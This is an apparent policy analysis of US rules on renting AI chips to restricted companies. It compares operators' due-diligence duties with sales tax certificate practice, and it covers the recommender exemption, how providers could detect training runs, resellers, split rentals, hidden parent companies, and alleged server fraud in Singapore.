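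The limit applies to computing capacity, regardless of how long the rental lasts. A restricted company could rent 757 H200s for five years without reaching the limit, but renting 800 for one afternoon would exceed it on a literal reading. Running at 40% of their full speed on 16-bit numbers, 757 H200s perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. That is enough to train a useful model, but reaching 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years.

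The limit also covers "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single unit. The table shows how the limit applies to some hypothetical rentals, none of them for recommender systems.

| H200s rented to restricted companies | TPP | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| One customer, 750 chips at one site | 11,874,000 | No |
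| One customer, 800 chips at one site | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| One customer, 500 chips at each of two linked sites | 15,832,000 in total | Yes |
| One customer, 500 chips at each of two separate sites | 7,916,000 at each | No |
| Three customers, 300 chips each at one site | 14,248,800 in total | Yes, if the limit covers all of them together |

The last row is uncertain because the bureau's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "companies" in one place and access for "an entity" in another. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and how operators must add up capacity key issues for public comments. It also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to restricted companies from the rest. Until the bureau clarifies its wording, a cautious operator would add up the capacity it provides to all its restricted customers.

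The fourth row seems to give companies a reason to split their rentals, as bank customers did when they broke large transactions into smaller ones. A company that wants 5,000 chips could rent 500 from each of ten unrelated operators. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connections between distant buildings are slow. It would work much better for answering users' questions, since each site can work on its own.

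If the customer did connect the ten sites into one system, the sites might count as linked, but each operator would see only its own 500 chips. Only the customer is certain to know about the other nine sites. An operator could ask the customer to declare them, much as small buyers would have been asked about their other suppliers under the Diffusion Rule.

### An exemption for recommending shoes

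The Bureau of Industry and Security left commercial recommender systems out of the license requirement because they "do not pose the same national security threat". This use-based exemption is harder to administer than the sales tax exemption for factory packaging, because a customer can switch chips to another use, while a manufacturer can't reuse plastic film that already wraps its products. For example, a retailer that runs a recommender system on H200s in the afternoon can train a language model on them at night.

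Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H200s in Thailand, runs its recommender system on 1,400 of them and uses the other 600 for a chatbot. If chips used for recommendations don't count toward the limit, only 600 × 15,832 = 9,499,200 TPP counts, and the operator doesn't need a license under section 744.24. If the retailer's engineers then move another 200 chips to the chatbot, the total rises to 12,665,600 TPP and the operator needs one. The retailer's bill would be the same, and the operator might not notice the change.

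People will also argue about what counts as a recommender system. A shopping chatbot that suggests shoes is recommending products, but it may run on a general language model that can also write computer code. As in the Kentucky dispute over salads and Italian ices, the two sides could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the category, and a customer's signature wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

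An operator that wants to rely on the exclusion could start with public information about the customer. An established shopping app with millions of users needs a recommender system, while a company whose only product is a language model would need a convincing explanation of why it qualifies. Such information supports the claim that the customer has some exempt use, but not that it will use all 2,000 chips that way. Toolpushers made a similar mistake when it treated a customer's permit as proof of how the customer would use the valves.

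The operator could therefore ask the customer to name the system in a written statement, say how many chips it needs and promise to give notice before using them for anything else. It could also put the exempt work on separate machines, so that the customer would have to ask the operator to move a job to the chatbot. This wouldn't prove what software the customer runs on those machines, but it would make undisclosed changes harder.

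### Relying on the customer's signature

The bureau's summary of the rule mentions no release from liability for an operator that accepted a signed statement. It does mention "robust due diligence", which is nearly the opposite of what section 317 requires of a seller. An operator must rely on the knowledge test for its defense unless section 744.24 explicitly protects it.

Suppose a customer in Singapore signs a statement that it is headquartered there and has no parent company elsewhere. The operator checks the company register, finds nothing to contradict this, and rents it 1,000 H200s. If the customer has hidden a parent in Beijing well enough, the operator lacks the knowledge that would trigger the license requirement. The statement is useful evidence of what the operator believed and why.

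Two months later, a company in Shenzhen pays the bill. There may be an innocent explanation, but the signed statement no longer excuses the operator from asking for it. If the operator ignores the payment, officials could argue that it deliberately avoided finding out. A seller in a Streamlined state who received a similarly odd payment could usually accept it without rechecking the buyer's exemption certificate.

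It is less clear what happens to an operator that does almost no checking and suspects nothing. The bureau says companies must perform due diligence "as part of complying with this new control". Officials might treat careless checking as a violation in itself, or only as evidence that the operator preferred not to know. On the second reading, a merely careless operator might escape liability, while one that recorded suspicious facts and did nothing about them would not. That would somewhat perversely reward operators for not looking, although an operator with no checks at all would have trouble convincing anyone that it was merely careless.

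### Objections and canceled business

The Commerce Department issued the 132-page rule without asking for comments first, which the export control statute allows. The rule is already in force, and the public has until January 19, 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster also objects that the rule contains "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave restricted companies remote access. This matters a lot to operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions when they signed Chinese tenants.

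Nvidia began limiting such rentals before the rule appeared. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's partners faced a 51% non-Chinese quota. Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that after the bureau announced the rule, Nvidia warned customers they could be sued for serving Chinese clients.

Some operators seem to have given up on Chinese tenants. Within days, sellers were offering thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips, a newer model than the H200, that they had meant for data centers serving Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, attributes this to people in the market, including the president of an AI hardware marketplace. Data centers in Asia were also offering spare capacity to American customers, and rental prices had dipped. AIAIAI.FYI,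 citing the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that $12.58 billion in AI cloud business has been delayed or canceled since the rule.

These are early reports, and a delayed deal may still go ahead if the bureau grants a license. But the reports are consistent with the earlier calculation about penalties. An operator that risks losing its supply of chips has good reason to turn away a Chinese customer, even one that could truthfully claim the recommender exclusion. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry objected to the rule and warned of countermeasures.

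Others doubt that the rule covers enough. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Because the rule is based on exports, it could have the strange result that such a company has more trouble renting American chips in Thailand than in Texas.

They also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that the value of servers China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so the gap suggests that many servers arrive through other countries. Some are ordinary servers that need no license, but high average prices convinced the analysts that many contain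 AI chips. If they are right, a company that can't rent chips abroad may be able to buy smuggled ones at home, which a cloud provider's customer form would not reveal.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the export control statute so that the Commerce Department could regulate remote access directly, without tying its rules to the export or transfer of a chip. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it hadn't become law by early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among pending legislation.

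If the bill passes, the department could require a license for the rental, possibly including rentals by foreign customers of data centers in the United States. The department would still have to decide how much an operator must find out about those customers and whether the operator may rely on their answers.

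## What a cloud provider can see of its customers' use

A cloud provider runs the equipment its customers rent, so it has records of their activity that a shop never gets. These records mostly cover electricity and traffic, but legal rules often depend on who is using the equipment and for what purpose.

### What the provider has on file

Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers and interviewed six of them to find out what data providers already collect. Customers supply their own names, addresses and card details, and can fake much of this information. They can hardly falsify the billing records, because the provider itself records which chips it supplied, how many and for how long. Providers also log power use and the traffic between machines to keep the equipment running, and some log how busy each chip and its memory are. A customer can distort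 these technical logs by changing how its software runs, but this usually makes the software less efficient.

The provider doesn't normally see the customer's code, its data, the settings of a training run or the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). According to Heim and colleagues, providers look at customer data only with permission, when legally compelled, or when necessary to keep the equipment running.

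Cloud providers can see a good deal from outside a customer's virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on the provider's hardware. *CloudFormer* (2025), a paper on predicting how fast programs will run in the cloud, assumes that privacy prevents providers from looking inside. Its method still uses 103 measurements from the host machine, such as how often the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. These measurements describe ordinary processors, but AI chips have their own counters.

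Some customers rent "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which they install all the software themselves. The provider then has no software layer on the machine from which to measure their use. It still has billing records and can measure network traffic and electricity use.

### Counting a customer's operations

The amount of computing is the easiest thing to check:

operations = chips × peak rate × utilization × seconds

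Utilization is the share of the peak rate that the customer's software achieves. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H200s for 90 days and declares that it will perform no more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU presumes that models above that threshold carry systemic risk, and their developers must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks, according to *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale.

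An H200 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days last 7,776,000 seconds. At 40% utilization:

1,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴

That is less than a third of the ceiling. But the utilization is only an estimate, and the peak rate depends on the customer's software, because an H200 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The table gives the 90-day total under different assumptions.

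| Utilization | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 65% | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 100% | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

With 16-bit numbers, the customer couldn't reach 10²⁵ operations even at full speed. With 8-bit numbers, it would have to average more than 65% of full speed for three months to reach that total, which would be unusually high for a real training run. The provider could reasonably accept this declaration based on its own invoice.

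A declared ceiling of 5 × 10²⁴ would be harder to check, because the answer would depend on the number format and how busy the chips were. Even measurements might not show whether a customer had stayed under it. The EU guidelines let developers estimate their computing by tracking chips, provided the estimate is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, if the estimate were 6.2 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be anywhere from 4.3 to 8.0 × 10²⁴.

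Published estimates vary too. Heim and colleagues calculated that performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100 chips at 34% utilization. The fastest H100 has the same peak rate as the H200, and at that rate the formula gives about 38,000 chips.

Electricity use is a poor measure of how much computing a customer does. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy that an older Nvidia chip, the A100, used per operation. It ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format, so the same electricity could power up to 25 times as much computing. In their worst case, a power reading couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the format its operator had declared. Under the most favorable conditions, which included rerunning the declared work, the figure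 fell to 5.9%, but a cloud provider would need the customer's code to rerun it. Metering the whole building adds further error, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), because someone has to subtract the energy used by cooling and other equipment.

The invoice gives a firmer upper limit, but only for the customer's work with this provider. The customer may have trained ten small models instead of one large one, or started training a model with this provider and finished it elsewhere. Heim and colleagues therefore recommended watching the rate of computing as well as the total. They doubted that developers could split a large run among providers, since a next-generation model needs roughly ten times as much computing as the last one. To keep each share below a threshold set just above what current models need, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with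 enough chips.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that newer training methods need less communication between sites, which makes it considerably easier to split a run. A provider might notice steady traffic to another company's data center, but it would need that company's records to calculate the total computing power used.

### The rhythm of training

Providers can also learn something about the type of work a customer is running. Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs of 2024 to stand out because they would keep tens of thousands of connected chips steadily busy while exchanging little data with the internet. A service that answers users' questions, by contrast, has to exchange data with those users.

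Training also differs from inference in its computation and power use. Inference only passes data forward through a model. Training does this too, then works backward to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. When many chips train one model together, they calculate, exchange results and start again about once a second, drawing less power during the exchange. A chatbot service keeps adding and dropping users' requests, so its power use has no regular cycle.

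*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) draws on 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as video rendering, on nine models of Nvidia chip. The researchers read nine of the chips' built-in counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. A program then classified half-minute stretches from runs it hadn't learned from. It was right 98.2% of the time and mistook 3.06% of the other work for training.

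They also spent five rounds disguising training and improving the program in response. On a disguise that was new to it, the program was right 95.2% of the time on average. Against disguises designed with inside knowledge of the program, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. Disguised training was easier to catch on several chips than on one, which is encouraging because large training runs use thousands.

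A customer that controls all the software on a machine might falsify the built-in counters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoided that problem by using a sensor clamped around the power cables of a single H200. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't been trained on. Training was easiest to recognize while the chip was updating the weights.

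Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 samples of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the samples for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%, but they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so the result is weaker evidence that the method would catch a new disguise. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

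A provider would probably rather install one power meter than thousands of sensors. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the readings of a single meter for a whole facility. Their method detects the regular rhythm in power use during training and tracks it as it drifts, for example when one overheated chip makes all the others wait. In five-minute windows, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the windows where inference had replaced the main training run. The best disguise they tried escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of runs, but in a small test, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% more computing.

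The main weakness of this evidence is scale. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. The facility study used simulated data, and its model of inference hadn't been checked against real measurements. None of these studies recorded a commercial training run on thousands of chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may also stop being a reliable basis for rules as developers improve models through fine-tuning and by using more computing to answer each question. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from their scores, so much of the training consists of inference. A classifier could therefore label every half-minute of a job correctly without settling how the law should describe the whole job.

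### Which statements the records can test

The table compares what a customer might declare with what the provider could use to check it.

| The customer's statement | What the provider can compare it with | What that settles |
|---|---|---|
| "We will use 1,000 chips for 90 days" | The invoice | Nearly everything |
| "We will stay below 10²⁵ operations" | The invoice and, if needed, chip utilization | An upper limit for this provider's chips |
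| "We will only run inference" | Power, chip activity and network traffic | A probable answer, less certain if the customer disguises the work |
| "The model will help design medicines" | Usually nothing without the code or data | Very little |
| "The model is for our own use" | Payments and the destinations of outgoing data | Little, unless something contradicts it |

The medicine example is difficult because chips perform much the same calculations whatever the data describe. A model that learns from protein data could help design a drug or a toxin, and its electricity use would be similar either way. Some broad claims about the model may be easier to test. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that was 95% accurate on AI jobs with ten different model designs, so a provider might notice if a customer claimed the recommender exclusion for a language model.

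Customers may eventually be able to prove more about their use without handing over their files. Confidential computing relies on a protected area, found in many modern chips, that can keep code and data secret while confirming selected facts about them. In principle, a customer could use it to show that a training run didn't include a particular set of data. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated such uses in commercial operation.

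Even confidential computing wouldn't reveal who benefits. A finished model leaves the data center as a file. The provider can record the size of the transfer and the address it went to, but the customer can then send the file to anyone.

### Measuring without reading the files

AI developers have good reason to worry about a provider that studies their work, especially one that sells its own AI models. Rahman and Tajdari respond that their counters record only physical effects. A temperature reading contains no code or training data, so a provider can use it to recognize training without seeing either.

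Very detailed readings of a chip's physical signals can reveal more about a customer's use than slow, coarse ones. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used such signals to work out the design and weights of AI models, and even to reconstruct what users had typed. A provider with a similar sensor could learn much more than whether its customer was training. But Rahman and Tajdari took one reading a second, while Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million, and both classifiers were about 97% to 98% accurate. A provider that only wants to recognize training therefore has little reason to collect the more revealing data.

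Heim and colleagues would also limit the checks to the few companies that rent enough chips to train the most advanced models. Privacy laws mostly protect individuals, so they restrict data about these companies less. Providers could keep the readings to themselves and tell the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Trade secrets would still need protection, for instance limits on which employees may see the readings and how long the provider keeps them.

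### Thirty honest customers

Rahman and Tajdari found that reading the built-in counters didn't measurably slow the customer's work, while a more detailed monitoring tool lengthened running times by 1,200% to 5,300%. For the facility method, a meter that takes two readings a second would be enough if it doesn't average them over more than half a second.

Mistakes are likely to be a bigger problem. Suppose 1,000 customers declare that they only run inference, and ten are lying. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates applied to whole customers, the classifier would catch all or nearly all of the ten. It would also flag about 30 of the 990 honest customers, so about three out of four flagged customers would be honest. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each alarm led to a report to a regulator.

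The provider could instead respond to an alarm by questioning the customer. If an engineer spent eight hours on each of the 40 flagged customers, at the $118 an hour that the Bureau of Industry and Security assumed for identity checks, the total cost would be $37,760, or about 0.7% of the earlier $5,400,000 rental. Small providers would find it harder to hire the engineer and collect the recordings a classifier needs, so they might have to share both.

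Longer observation also helps detect large training runs. In the facility study, Kimpson and colleagues scored each five-minute window by how unusual it would be without a large training run. A typical window scores less than 1, and a window scores 5 if only 1% of windows without such a run would be as unusual. Their test multiplies the scores and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000, which takes five windows in a row that each score 5 (5⁵ = 3,125). In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised only three false alarms.

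Observing for longer doesn't help an honest customer whose work always resembles training. A company that runs a model over millions of stored documents may show the same regular pattern of activity as training, because its chips repeat the same steps together. More readings would only make the test give the wrong answer with higher confidence, so the provider would have to ask what the customer was doing.

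### A reason not to look

A rule that depends on what providers know could also discourage them from running the classifier, since a positive result might lose them a profitable rental. The same problem could arise with checks on a customer's ownership.

Export law's rule on deliberate avoidance clearly covers a manager who tells staff to ignore an alarm, but it may not cover a company that never bought a classifier, especially if its competitors haven't either.

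Rules should specify which records a provider must keep and how often it must review them, so that failing to review them is itself a violation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares reviews of computing logs to tax audits. A provider can review its logs much sooner than a tax auditor can review a taxpayer's records, though, while the customer's computing job is still running.

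Customer attestation works less well when the provider and the AI developer have close financial ties. Heim and colleagues warned that both then gain from fast progress and might collude on false reports. They also warned that a developer with its own data center has no independent seller. A signed statement adds little in that case, because the same company writes and receives it. For both situations, Heim and colleagues suggested whistleblower protections and direct inspections.

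### How much ignorance is left

When a rental begins, a cloud provider knows little more about the customer's plans than a shop would, but after a week it has a week of readings on power use and network traffic. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H200s and says it will use them to answer shoppers' questions. If the chips' power use rises and falls together once a second, day and night, while few requests arrive from outside, the provider can no longer claim that it had no reason to inquire.

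Suppose another customer says it is training a protein model for a drug company in Basel, but the model is for somebody else. The number of chips, the pattern of use and the network traffic all fit the declaration. The provider then knows as little as the seller of plastic film, and has a similar claim to be released from liability.

US export rules currently depend mostly on facts that usage records can't show, such as where the customer's parent company has its headquarters. Usage records would help more with rules about the size or type of a job, such as the EU's threshold or the 2024 proposal to require reports of foreign training runs. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's objection that providers couldn't recognize a reportable model is now somewhat weaker. Providers probably still can't tell whether a model would be good at cyberattacks, but it has become much harder for them to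 claim that they can't recognize a large training run.

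## Resellers, subsidiaries and hidden parents

A cloud provider's customer may be another cloud company that rents chips solely to rent them out again. The provider then knows its customer but not the people using the chips. Sales tax rules have always had to cover resale, because most goods pass through several businesses before anyone uses them.

### Three sales and one tax

Suppose a factory sells printers to a wholesaler, the wholesaler sells them to a shop, and the shop sells them to the public in a state with an 8% sales tax. The wholesaler gives the factory a resale certificate and the shop gives one to the wholesaler, so neither the factory nor the wholesaler charges tax. Both buyers have registered with the state, and their certificates normally show their registration numbers. The shop adds the 8% tax to the price its customers pay and sends it to the state.

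The table compares this with a VAT like Chile's, in which each business pays tax on the difference between its sales and its purchases. For simplicity, the factory has no purchases.

| Sale | Price of the 100 printers | Sales tax paid to the state | VAT paid to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory to wholesaler | $60,000 | $0 | $4,800 |
| Wholesaler to shop | $75,000 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Shop to the public | $100,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |

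If everyone is honest, the state receives $8,000 under either tax. With the sales tax, all of it comes from the shop.

Suppose the shop lies and keeps ten of the printers for its own staff. It owes $600 in use tax on the $7,500 it paid for them. In a Streamlined state, the wholesaler owes nothing if it has a complete certificate, so the state has to audit the shop to find the untaxed printers.

The state fares worse if the shop sells all 100 printers, collects the $8,000 and closes without paying it to the state. Both certificates were true, because both buyers did resell the printers, so even a state with a strict good-faith rule would have little basis for billing the wholesaler. The state has a claim against the shop, but the shop has no money, so the state probably loses the whole $8,000. Under the VAT, it would already have received $6,000 from the other two businesses.

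A VAT is vulnerable to "missing trader" fraud, in which a firm charges its customer VAT and disappears with the money, and the customer then claims the tax back from the government. Singapore's goods and services tax is a VAT, and in June 2026 a court there sentenced a key member of one such syndicate to six years in prison, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Key Member Behind Goods And Services Tax Missing Trader Fraud Syndicate Sentenced* (2026).

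An American state at least has a reason to look for the shop, because it issued the registration number and expects regular tax returns from whoever holds it. If the returns stop, or show far fewer sales than the wholesaler's records suggest, the state knows which business to ask.

### The uniform resale certificate

Resellers often buy from suppliers in other states. The Multistate Tax Commission, an agency through which states coordinate their tax policies, publishes a resale certificate for these purchases. The 2019 version listed 37 states that accepted it, many with conditions. According to Cram's *MTC Uniform Sales & Use Tax Exemption Certificate* (2019), the certificate is most often used by businesses registered in their home state that want to buy from a supplier in another.

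The buyer describes its business and the goods, and enters its registration numbers. It promises to pay the tax itself if it uses anything it bought tax-free, or to tell the seller so that the seller can bill it. It signs under penalty of perjury. The certificate then covers every later order until the buyer cancels it or the state revokes it.

Under a paragraph headed "Caution to Seller", a seller can accept the certificate in good faith only if it takes care that the goods are of a type the buyer normally resells, rents out or builds into its own products. An office supply shop's order for 100 printers easily meets this standard, but the seller should question a restaurant that places the same order "for resale". The seller doesn't have to ask who will buy the printers from the shop.

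Some states replace this test with their own. In Illinois, the seller must confirm that the buyer's registration number is valid, but doesn't have to work out whether the buyer intends to resell. Alabama holds each retailer responsible for deciding whether the buyer's claim is valid.

The form's notes on three states are especially relevant to rented computing. Maine has no exemption for goods that a business buys to rent out, and Illinois has only narrow ones. For most rentals, both states tax the rental company's purchase and don't need resale certificates from its customers. South Dakota lets a business buy a service tax-free for resale only if it buys the service for a current customer, doesn't use it, and passes it on unchanged. A cloud reseller that rented 1,000 chips, kept 200 for its own model and added its own software to the rest would fail that test. A similar test could help a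 provider distinguish resellers from customers that mainly want the chips for themselves.

States have also brought more resellers into their registration systems. After the Supreme Court's *Wayfair* decision in 2018, most states with a sales tax began requiring out-of-state sellers to register once their sales in the state passed a threshold, as Cram described in *Update to Uniform Sales & Use Tax Resale Certificate* (2020). A reseller may therefore have to file returns in a state where it has no building or staff.

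### From the chip maker to the last customer

In a supply chain for computing power, a chip maker in California might sell to a server maker, which sells to a data center in Malaysia. The data center rents 1,000 chips to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to a customer that could be anywhere. As in the printer chain, each company deals mainly with the next one.

For sales tax, the factory needs only the wholesaler's certificate. It doesn't have to track where the printers go next, because the duty to collect the tax has passed down the chain. But under US export rules, whether a sale near the top of the chain needs a license can depend on the customer at the bottom. The server maker may have to know something about a company three steps away, and a statement from the data center contains only what the data center has learned or chosen to pass on.

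The last customer also owes the government no money. When the shop in the printer example disappears, the state is missing $8,000 that it expected. If a reseller in Singapore rents chips to a Chinese company without telling anyone, the customer still pays the reseller and the reseller still pays the data center. No account shows a shortfall, so officials can't tell a reseller that hides its customers from one that has nothing to report.

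A reseller of computing also has no unsold stock for an auditor to count. The auditor could compare the chip-hours the reseller bought with those it sold, but that wouldn't reveal a false name on an invoice.

The data center does have one advantage over the wholesaler, which can't get its printers back. The chips are still in the data center's building, so if it learns that a reseller's customer lied, it can cut off access the same day.

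### Thirty days to drop a reseller

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) covers any foreign person that opens a cloud account to supply others. The American provider would have to ensure that each of these foreign resellers had and followed a written customer identification program. The program would have to meet nearly the same standards as the provider's own, including checks on beneficial owners.

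A reseller based in the United States counts as a provider, so it would need a program too. It could adopt the original provider's program if that provider agreed.

The provider would notify the department before supplying a new foreign reseller and send a certification for each reseller every year. If officials asked for a reseller's program, the provider would have ten days to hand it over. These documents describe the reseller's procedures and include the number of customers it couldn't identify. The provider still might not know who was using its machines, because the documents don't list the identified customers.

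The provider would have to take steps to close a reseller's account if it received evidence that the reseller wasn't running its program, or wasn't making good-faith efforts to prevent cyberattacks. Once the provider knew that the reseller had failed to fix the problems, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. The same deadline would apply if continuing the relationship would increase the risk of misuse for cyberattacks.

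This is much stricter than the rule for printers, because a wholesaler can keep supplying a shop that is careless with its customers' paperwork.

A large customer can still do a lot of computing in thirty days. In that time, 1,000 H200s running at 40% of their full speed on 16-bit numbers perform about 10²⁴ operations, a third of the total for the 90-day run in the earlier examples. The deadline also starts only when the provider knows about the failure, and a provider that never tests its resellers' checks may not find out. It could test them fairly cheaply by trying to open an account under a false name, but the proposal doesn't require this.

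The proposal is less clear about longer chains of resellers. If one foreign reseller supplies another, the second has no contract with the American provider. The proposal might still cover the second reseller, since it applies to providers that "contract with, enable, or otherwise allow" foreign resellers. The provider would then be responsible for the procedures of a company it had never dealt with. The first reseller would at least have to identify the second as its customer.

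### Four providers and four true statements

A customer can also hide the size of a project without lying to anyone. Suppose a rule requires a report on any job of more than 10²⁵ operations, and a customer plans one of 1.2 × 10²⁵. It rents a quarter of the computing power from each of four providers and tells each one that it will perform 3 × 10²⁴ operations on that provider's chips. Each statement is true, and the provider that receives it can confirm it from its own invoices.

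Sales tax gives buyers no reason to split purchases among sellers. A company that buys $1,000,000 of taxable equipment at 8% owes $80,000 whether it uses one seller or ten, because the tax is a percentage of the price. A rule with a threshold encourages splitting, as the $10,000 reporting rule for banks did.

A provider could ask about the customer's total use everywhere, including use by related companies. A customer over the threshold would then have to admit it or lie, and a lie might be punishable. But the provider would have invoices only for its own quarter of the job and would have to take the customer's word for the rest.

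Providers could compare records, but the 2024 proposal would have made that harder by requiring them to withhold identification records from third parties, with exceptions for lawful sharing and for threat information exchanged among American providers. The annual forms wouldn't have helped the government add up one customer's use either, because they would have given the number of accounts rather than the chips each customer used. A state tax department can more easily add up a reseller's purchases, because the reseller's registration number appears on the certificates in its suppliers' files.

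Some orders are split for innocent reasons. A reseller may fill one large order with capacity from four data centers because no single one has enough free chips. Its customer might not know where the work runs, and none of the four data centers would learn about the others from an honest statement by that customer.

Splitting works best for inference and smaller training runs, and it doesn't always require several providers. Three subsidiaries of one parent can each open an account with the same provider, and if the provider doesn't know about the parent, it sees three medium-sized customers.

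### Who owns the company in Singapore

A tax official usually doesn't need to know who owns a shop. A registered shop can buy goods for resale if they suit its business, and it owes the tax wherever its owner lives. The resale certificate therefore has no line for a parent company, so it offers no model for identifying one.

Under the export rules, whether a sale needs a license can depend on who the buyer's parent company is. The person who signs for a subsidiary may not know who the ultimate parent is. An office manager in Singapore could truthfully write that a company in the British Virgin Islands owns the business, without knowing that the owner of that company is in Hangzhou. The seller can look up the first owner, but it may find no public record of the second.

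A form designed for one rule may also miss information that another rule requires. Suppose the parent in Hangzhou is a listed company whose largest shareholder has 15%. Nobody reaches the 2024 proposal's 25% threshold for beneficial owners, so the subsidiary might name only the managers who control it. That answer could be correct and still leave out where the parent is headquartered, which is the fact that matters for an export license.

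Sellers also had reason to be confused about the license rule. The requirement concerning foreign subsidiaries dates from November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule moved it to another part of the regulations, and the government then declined to enforce that rule, so companies asked whether the older requirement still applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that a seller needs a license to export advanced chips to a company if that company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of the places that the November rule later covered, such as China. The subsidiary's own location doesn't matter. In June the bureau added in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance covers products containing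 the chips, so a server maker can't avoid the requirement by installing the chips before selling them.

A seller therefore has to find out where its customer is headquartered, whether the customer has a parent, and where its ultimate parent is based. The guidance gives no method for doing so and doesn't mention customer statements. The law firm Holland & Knight advised exporters and resellers to investigate the corporate structure and headquarters of both customers and end users (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The government had separately published red flags to help sellers avoid having their chips diverted, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

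Even a thorough investigation might not protect the seller. In 2023 the requirement applied only if the seller had "knowledge" of the buyer's headquarters or parent. The Diffusion Rule moved the requirement to another provision, which Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* points out has no such condition and so imposes strict liability. A server maker that accepts a convincing but false statement about a buyer's parent would violate the rule even if it could not have discovered the truth. Under section 317 of the Streamlined agreement, a seller deceived in the same way would owe nothing.

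Hogan Lovells wrote this before the bureau formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, so the standard may have changed. If it hasn't, the law is stricter for a company that sells chips to a disguised subsidiary than for a data center that rents to one, because the November rule on remote access does require knowledge.

The May guidance was more lenient toward data centers that already had the chips. It let "bona fide operators" keep using and servicing them until further notice, if their activities were otherwise consistent with the regulations. Rosenbaum and Levitt noticed that the guidance doesn't define the term. An operator that had hidden its parent from the seller presumably wouldn't qualify, but one that had never been asked about its parent might.

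### Servers that went on to Malaysia

A supplier that relies on the buyer's account of the end user can be misled, as alleged in criminal charges in Singapore. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), officers of three companies in the Aperia group bought servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. They allegedly told the suppliers, falsely, that an Aperia company would be the end user. A fourth company, Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Super Micro that it would hold the servers and lease them to other companies.

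These are allegations. As of early July, the four people charged so far hadn't entered pleas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026).

The test on the uniform resale certificate might not have caught the alleged lies. A group that includes a cloud company could plausibly want servers for its own use, and leasing them out is an ordinary business. A supplier might have wondered why a company called Luxuriate Your Life was in that business, but a more typical name would have removed even that clue.

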